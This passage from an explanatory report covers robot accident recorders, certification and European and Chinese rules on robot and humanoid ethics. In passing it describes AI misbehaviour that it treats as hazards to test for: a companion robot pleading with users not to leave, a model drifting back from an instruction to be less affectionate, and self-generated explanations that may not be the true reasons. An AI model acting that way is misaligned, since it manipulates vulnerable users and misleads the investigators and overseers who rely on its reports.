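The owner should normally control access to the robot's log, but investigators also need access if she is dead or unconscious. Manufacturers have sometimes refused to hand over data. Salvini and colleagues cite Amazon, which in 2017 resisted a police request for data from a murder suspect's Echo speaker. A home robot's log could be encrypted with two keys, one held by the owner and one by an independent body that may use it only after a serious accident. Adopting aviation's ban on using safety evidence to punish people would also make households more willing to accept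 a recorder. But it would hinder an injured user who needed the log to claim compensation, so she should have a right to her own copy.

### Recorders for robots that learn

Winfield promised in May 2022 to extend the draft, but no later version seems to have appeared by December 2026. The project built recorders for the e-puck, for a robot called MIRO, and for its staged accidents. Oxford's Responsible Technology Institute describes a meeting where the project also presented the standard to parliamentarians and robotics experts. No manufacturer seems to have announced a robot for sale with a recorder built to the draft.

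Meanwhile, the decision field has become harder to fill in as robots have come to use large neural networks. "Obstacle detected" is a true reason for a turn if a programmer wrote a rule that turns the robot when it detects an obstacle. A large neural network has no such rule to copy into the log. Logging a reason that the network generates on request would help little, because it may not be the real one.

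It would be more useful to record everything that went into the decision: the images, the instruction, the exact version of the model and any random numbers it used. Investigators could then run the model again to see whether it repeats the mistake. They could also do something that is impossible with a human witness, which is to change one thing at a time, such as removing a shadow from the image, to find out what caused the mistake. Why-because analysis uses the same test of causes.

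Such a log needs much more memory. If a model receives ten images a second, each the size of those in the draft's example, 32 gigabytes would hold less than three hours. Recording one frame every ten seconds, as the draft suggests, would omit 99 of every 100 images the model used. The robot could keep every image from the last few minutes and a sparser record of earlier hours, provided that a signal stops it from overwriting them after an accident.

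The draft has no standard field for the version of the AI model, so a manufacturer would have to add one. It also names only one manufacturer and one responsible person. *SoK* (2026), a review of security and privacy in robots that run on large AI models, notes that a single robot may involve a model provider, a robot maker, a cloud service, a systems integrator and the organisation that uses it. The review finds that people trying to assign responsibility after an incident often lack the evidence they need. If the model runs in the cloud, its provider may replace it soon after an accident, and investigators could then no longer repeat the decision, even with a perfect log from the robot. The provider's contract would have to require it to keep old versions available.

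Robots that keep learning after delivery pose another problem, because each one gradually ends up with its own version of the software. *ARC*, a proposal for governing such robots, would monitor them by keeping audit logs and confirming the software version, but it lists both among the parts that still need specifying. Each robot would at least have to save a copy of its model before every change, so that investigators could test the one that was running when an accident happened.

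## Certification, regulation and who can demand compliance

Most of the guidance on hazards, transparency and recorders is voluntary, so a manufacturer can ignore it unless someone it depends on insists on compliance. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation trade association A3, told a conference on humanoid robots that standards are not law, but that companies have to follow them once customers or regulators demand certification.

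### How a voluntary standard gains force

| Route | Who can insist | What happens if the robot falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A buyer, such as a care home | The buyer can reject the robot or claim damages |
| Public procurement | A hospital authority or council | The manufacturer loses the bid |
| Insurance | The company that insures the manufacturer or the care home | The insurer charges more or refuses cover |
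| Legislation that cites the standard | A regulator | The manufacturer may not sell the robot |
| Lawsuit | An injured person | The court may treat the shortfall as evidence of carelessness |

The wording of a contract has to be exact. Nobody can conform to BS 8611, so rather than demand conformity, a care home could demand the supplier's written assessment of every hazard in the guide, level 4 transparency for accident investigators under IEEE 7001, and an independent assessor's report on both. If the robot's log then contained no reasons for its decisions, the care home could refuse to pay. A family buying one robot does not have the bargaining power to demand these terms.

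Insurers have reason to demand good logs, since they pay the claims after an accident. They have less reason to care about a child who grows too attached to a toy, because her parents are unlikely to make a claim.

In China, companies are free to ignore a recommended national standard until a regulation cites it. The standard then becomes binding in practice within the regulation's scope, according to IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”*. In November 2026, China's industry ministry consulted on draft rules that would give every robot leaving a factory its own product code, in a format taken from such a standard.

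The European Union takes a softer approach. It asks its standards bodies to write *harmonised standards* that give technical detail to a law's general requirements. As the testing company Intertek (2026) explains, using them is voluntary, but a manufacturer that does so gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that the authorities presume the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer that uses another method has to show that it meets those requirements.

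### What an auditor can certify

BS 8611, IEEE 7000 and IEEE 7001 allow an auditor to reach quite different conclusions. IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd, adds its own criteria on accountability, privacy, transparency and algorithmic bias.

| Document or programme | What an auditor can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | The company considered each hazard, chose measures and checked them; the auditor can report this but cannot certify conformity | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
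| IEEE 7000 | The project followed the required process and kept its records | Whether the finished robot is good for its users |
| IEEE 7001 | The robot reaches particular levels of transparency for particular groups | Every ethical concern other than transparency |
| CertifAIEd | An AI system meets IEEE's criteria on the subjects assessed | Hazards outside those subjects, such as emotional dependence |

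An IEEE 7001 certificate should list the robot's level for each of the five groups, since a robot can comply by reaching level 1 for only one. Readers of a CertifAIEd certificate need to check whether it covers a person or a system, because IEEE certifies both. A company can employ a qualified assessor without having had its robot assessed.

If Gabbo's maker applied for CertifAIEd certification, it might name a responsible manager, protect the children's recordings, explain to parents how the toy works and show that it understands different accents equally well. Those steps would be valuable, but the toy could still answer a child's "I love you" with a reminder about guidelines. To cover that exchange, someone would have to write a requirement about children's emotional welfare and a test for it.

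Any certificate should also name the software version that the assessor examined. If the manufacturer later replaces the robot's AI model, the certificate no longer describes the current robot.

### European law on machines and AI

Two European laws matter most for robots. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) sets health and safety requirements for machines, and the AI Act (2024/1689) regulates AI systems according to their risk.

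The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers have asked to delay parts of it. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity provisions because the relevant standards would not be ready until late that year. A joint position paper hosted by IBF Solutions requested a delay of at least 24 months to the assessment procedures for AI systems. But the general date has not changed. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published in August by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, and an official paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly both give 20 January 2027.

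The AI Act's strictest duties fall on *high-risk* systems, which include AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product. A warehouse robot with a learned system for detecting people would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

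The table shows the main duties under each law for a robot whose safety depends on AI.

| Subject | Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | AI Act duties that machinery law must reflect by 2 August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The manufacturer assesses hazards, including those that arise as a machine's behaviour evolves | The provider manages risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life |
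| Logging | The machine records safety-related decisions and keeps the data for a year; a record of safety software versions lasts five years | The system logs events automatically, and the provider keeps logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | People can correct the machine at any time to keep it safe | People can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it |
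| Transparency | Where relevant, the machine tells its operators what it is going to do and why | The provider explains the system's abilities and limits to the organisation using it |

The Machinery Regulation's requirement that a machine explain its planned actions is close to the "why" function in IEEE 7001. The logs it requires resemble those of an ethical black box, but have the narrower purpose of letting manufacturers show a national authority, on request, that the machine conforms. The logging rules give someone like Rose no right to read the log after a fall.

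Articles 2 and 3 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* list the parts of the AI Act that the Commission has to carry over. They include Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Some makers of home robots may therefore have to report accidents that no public body currently investigates.

Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that they may need to pay an outside body to assess machinery in the highest-risk category. That category includes machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions. A robot's learned person-detector could therefore need outside assessment, while its chatbot would not.

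### Ethical hazards under European law

The emphasis on safety functions leaves out much of the harm that BS 8611 describes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) defines a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI that only assists users or adds convenience does not qualify. The chatbot in the toy Gabbo is not intended to prevent injuries, so it would probably not be high-risk on this ground.

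Three other parts of the AI Act could still apply to an affectionate robot:

- **Banned practices.** The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. Both bans have applied since February 2025.
- **Disclosure.** Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
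- **Emotion recognition.** AI that infers emotions from people's faces or voices is a high-risk use, with duties from 2 December 2027.

The ban on manipulation applies only where significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely. To act against a toy for making children dependent, an authority would need evidence of actual or likely harm, which the published risk assessments lack. The rule on emotion recognition may apply to more companion robots, since many makers advertise that their robots can detect their owners' emotions.

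Machinery left the high-risk regime after heavy lobbying. Caroli (2026) writes in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that the European Parliament wanted to exempt all the regulated product sectors, and that the German chancellor lobbied other governments and the Commission in support of industry. Of the twelve sectors, only machinery got the exemption. Toys stay under the Act, so any AI that performs a safety function in a toy must meet the high-risk rules by 2 August 2028.

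The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the Act's harmonised standards. They published the first one in October 2026, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, and were still developing the others. Companies therefore have a harmonised standard for organising their work, but not yet one for how well a robot must recognise a person.

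Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. EUROGIP points out that the Machinery Regulation's essential health and safety requirements still apply in full. An engineer selling a robot in February 2027 will have to show that its learned safety system is safe, probably without an agreed European test.

### China's guidelines for intelligent robots

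China has gone further than Europe in writing rules specifically about attachment to robots. On 30 November 2026, its science ministry published ethical guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots, meaning robots that can perceive, decide and act by themselves in changing surroundings. As Global Times reports, the five principles concern human well-being, human control, privacy, fairness and responsibility. The detailed provisions are more useful to an engineer:

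- A robot must carry a prominent marker of its robotic identity and must not imitate a human in ways that could mislead people.
- People must be able to pause, adjust or stop it.
- Developers of robots for children, older people or people with disabilities must assess the particular risks to them, including excessive dependence and emotional manipulation.
- Developers of companion robots must assess how hard it would be for someone to stop using the robot, and must give users a way to end the relationship.
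- Developers must not make longer use or stronger attachment an optimisation goal.

IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* reports that, under China's ethics guidelines, research and development on intelligent robots must be traceable and auditable. If a robot gains a major function, more autonomy or a new use, the developer must reassess its risks and, if necessary, repeat the ethics review.

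The ban on optimising for attachment is unusually practical to audit, because an auditor can ask which measurements the company used to train the robot and to choose between software versions. If the company chose the version that kept people talking longest, it should have to explain why. A company could optimise for "satisfaction" instead and get much the same result, so the auditor would also need to check whether satisfaction scores simply rise with hours of use.

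The guidelines probably have little legal force by themselves. In *《脑机接口研究伦理指引》和《人—非人动物嵌合体研究伦理指引》发布* (2024), the ministry offered researchers the same ethics subcommittee's guidelines on brain–computer interfaces "for reference". However, in its trial rules on ethics reviews, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), the ministry told organisations working on AI to set up an ethics committee if their research was ethically sensitive. Such a committee could refuse to approve a companion robot that ignored the guidelines.

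### A proposed mandatory standard for humanoids

Two days later, on 2 December, China's industry ministry proposed a stronger measure, a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. The standard has not been written yet, and the ministry is asking for comments from 3 to 9 December on a plan to write it, according to unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026). ABC Color reports that the plan allows 18 months, so the text would be ready around the middle of 2028. Public bodies, universities and the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft it.

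The ministry's reason is that humanoids are entering homes, care for older people and childcare without common binding rules on ethics. Global Times reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expects to make over 100,000 for the full year. In June, UBTech launched a lifelike companion. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* says it has silicone skin, can recognise and reproduce more than 20 emotional expressions and states, and costs around $137,000 for premium versions.

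周 and 张 (2026) report the main clauses in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, written for the state news agency Xinhua. Some clauses would be fairly easy to test, while others need a definition before anyone could design a test.

| Proposed clause | A possible test | What the drafters must settle first |
|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps indicating that it is a robot | Bring people in at random moments and ask what they are talking to | Whether a light is enough, or the robot must say so, and how often |
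| One touch turns off emotional mode | Use the switch in 200 conversations and count later expressions of affection | Which words, tones and gestures are emotional |
| The user actively confirms intimate contact | Stage a yes, a no and a silence, and count touches without a yes | Which contact is intimate, and who may confirm for someone else |
| The maker encrypts biometric data and clears data on time | Search the storage before and after the deadline | How long the robot may keep each kind of data |
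| Scrapping destroys all the robot's data | Plant data, scrap the robot and try to recover them | Whether copies in the cloud count |
| Each robot has a tamper-proof code | Pay specialists to alter it | Which attacks it must withstand |
| The robot does not encourage emotional dependence | Say goodbye in many ways and count attempts to make the user stay | What counts as encouragement |
| The robot limits excessive companionship | No test is possible without a threshold | How much company is too much, and for whom |

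Even the first clause is uncertain, because Xinhua's wording suggests a continuous reminder after the robot starts, while Eastern Eye describes an announcement at each start followed by periodic reminders. The difference matters to anyone who arrives after the robot has started, as with RoboTED.

The off switch works as intended only if the robot has an emotional mode that can be turned off. An engineer can disable a menu of programmed expressions, but a language model has no separate part that produces warmth. The switch might only add an instruction to be less affectionate, which the model could stop following after a long conversation. Testers should therefore keep talking to the robot for an hour after pressing the switch. They should also check that it still responds properly to a user who is frightened or in pain.

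Consent to intimate contact is harder in care than in romance. A robot that washes a man with dementia touches him intimately every morning. If it needs his consent each time, he may go unwashed, but if his daughter can consent once on his behalf, the robot may continue while he protests. A reasonable rule might let her authorise washing in general but require the robot to stop whenever he resists. Head Topics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* quotes Nancy Dai of City University of Hong Kong, who singles out the consent clause because people have rarely had to deal with physical intimacy with AI.

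For emotional dependence, it is easier to test the robot's behaviour than to measure the user's feelings. A robot that answers "goodnight" with "please don't leave me" fails the test whether or not the user minds. The permitted failure rate would have to be very low. If 100,000 companion robots each heard five goodbyes a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would still produce 500 appeals to stay every day. The test would miss a robot that never asks its owner to stay but is such pleasant company that the owner stops seeing friends.

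It may be impossible to define "excessive" companionship in a way that suits everyone. Five hours a day with a robot could crowd out a teenager's friendships, but for a housebound widow it might replace only television. The ministry seems to recognise the benefit to people like the widow, as TRT Haber's *Çin, insanların robotlara aşık olmasını önlemek için yeni kurallar hazırladı* reports that it wants companionship and safety functions, particularly for older people, to remain available without a paywall. The drafters will have to write one standard that both limits companionship and protects access to it.

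Binding rules can change products when the prohibition is clear. Chinese rules that took effect in July 2026 barred people under 18 from virtual partners in AI companion apps. According to Eastern Eye, companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then removed intimate role-play from some of their chatbots. Companies might not respond the same way to a vague rule, such as a limit on "excessive" company.

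### Safety standards for robots

International safety standards have much clearer tests, but they do not address most ethical hazards. The revision of ISO 13482 extends the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general, but including more types of robot will not by itself extend the standard to hazards such as deception or dependence.

ISO is also writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance. A two-legged robot may fall on the person who pressed the emergency stop, whereas an ordinary industrial robot stays where it is when its power is cut. Franklin told the conference that the drafters could not easily agree on what a humanoid was, since robots vary in their arms, legs and wheels. They therefore defined the category by stability, so it also includes four-legged and self-balancing wheeled robots.

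ISO approved the project in May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard, which they plan to publish around May 2028. It covers industrial mobile robots, so a humanoid that looks after someone at home would need other rules. For factories, it should specify things that no ethics document can, such as how a falling robot should behave when a worker is standing next to it.

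Separating safety from ethics has some advantages. Engineers can test a robot's falls in a laboratory, and engineers in different countries can probably agree on the results. If the same committee also had to decide how much affection a robot may show, settling the falling test might take years longer. But a buyer who sees a safety certificate may assume that somebody has also checked the robot's ethical behaviour. China's package at least makes the division visible, because the ministry has proposed separate mandatory standards for the electrical and mechanical safety of humanoids alongside the one on ethics.

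### Criticisms of standards and the people who write them

Companies often help to write the rules that will bind them. UBTech, which sells a companion robot with silicone skin, is helping to draft limits on emotional companionship. A ministry official chairs China's permanent committee for humanoid standards, but four of its five deputy chairmen come from robotics companies, including Unitree and AgiBot (SESEC, *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots*, 2026).

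Defenders of this arrangement can reply that a committee without manufacturers would write requirements nobody could meet. Franklin stresses that ISO works openly and by consensus. In China, more than 120 organisations took part in the committee's wider framework for humanoid standards, according to SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. But who takes part matters more than how many do, and a care-home resident can rarely spend three years attending meetings. Committees could pay user representatives to take part, and publish the reason for each major change to a draft. Readers could then see whether the limit on companionship was weakened, and at whose request.

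Another complaint is that the price of finished standards limits who can read them. BSI lists BS 8611 at £232, which is little for a robot manufacturer but a lot for a parent who wants to know which hazards a toymaker should have considered. The usual defence is that sales pay for producing standards. But IEEE gives away IEEE 7001, so other arrangements are possible.

The case for free access is much stronger once a standard has legal effect, because people should be able to read the rules that protect them. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that two non-profit organisations were entitled to see four harmonised standards, three of them about toys, because such standards form part of EU law. The ruling does not extend to BS 8611, which is neither harmonised nor binding.

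Certification can also reward a manufacturer's paperwork more than the quality of its robots. A company that writes a clear risk assessment, keeps minutes of its meetings and trains its staff may impress an auditor who never watches a child use the product. The manufacturer also usually pays the auditor and can hire a different one next time. It is a little worrying that Europe's first harmonised standard for the AI Act covers quality management, which concerns how an organisation works.

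Auditors cannot repeat every test, so they need records of which ones the company ran, but they should also examine some of the robots. An auditor could buy three in ordinary shops, without telling the manufacturer, and check whether they behave as documented. The auditor could repeat this after a major software update. This would cost more than reading files, but it would catch a company that had prepared a special robot for the test.

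The last worry is that rules based on one country's values could end up applying everywhere. ECNS's *Humanoid robotics making big strides* (2026) reports that no global standard for humanoids dominates yet, and that Xu Jincheng, founder of the Chinese sensor company PaXini, expects China may play a significant role in shaping such standards. Manufacturers may well sell robots designed for the Chinese market in other countries too. Head Topics cites researchers who think China's falling marriage and birth rates may have made its policymakers wary of anything that makes single life too comfortable. A country without that concern might limit robot companionship differently or not at all.

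British and American documents carry their own assumptions, so the problem is not unique to China. The EPSRC Principles, the AI Act and the Chinese guidelines also agree in calling for people to know that they are dealing with a machine. An international standard could start with such shared requirements and define how to measure more disputed behaviour, such as how often a robot asks its user to stay. Each country could then set its own limit, and a manufacturer would need only one set of tests.
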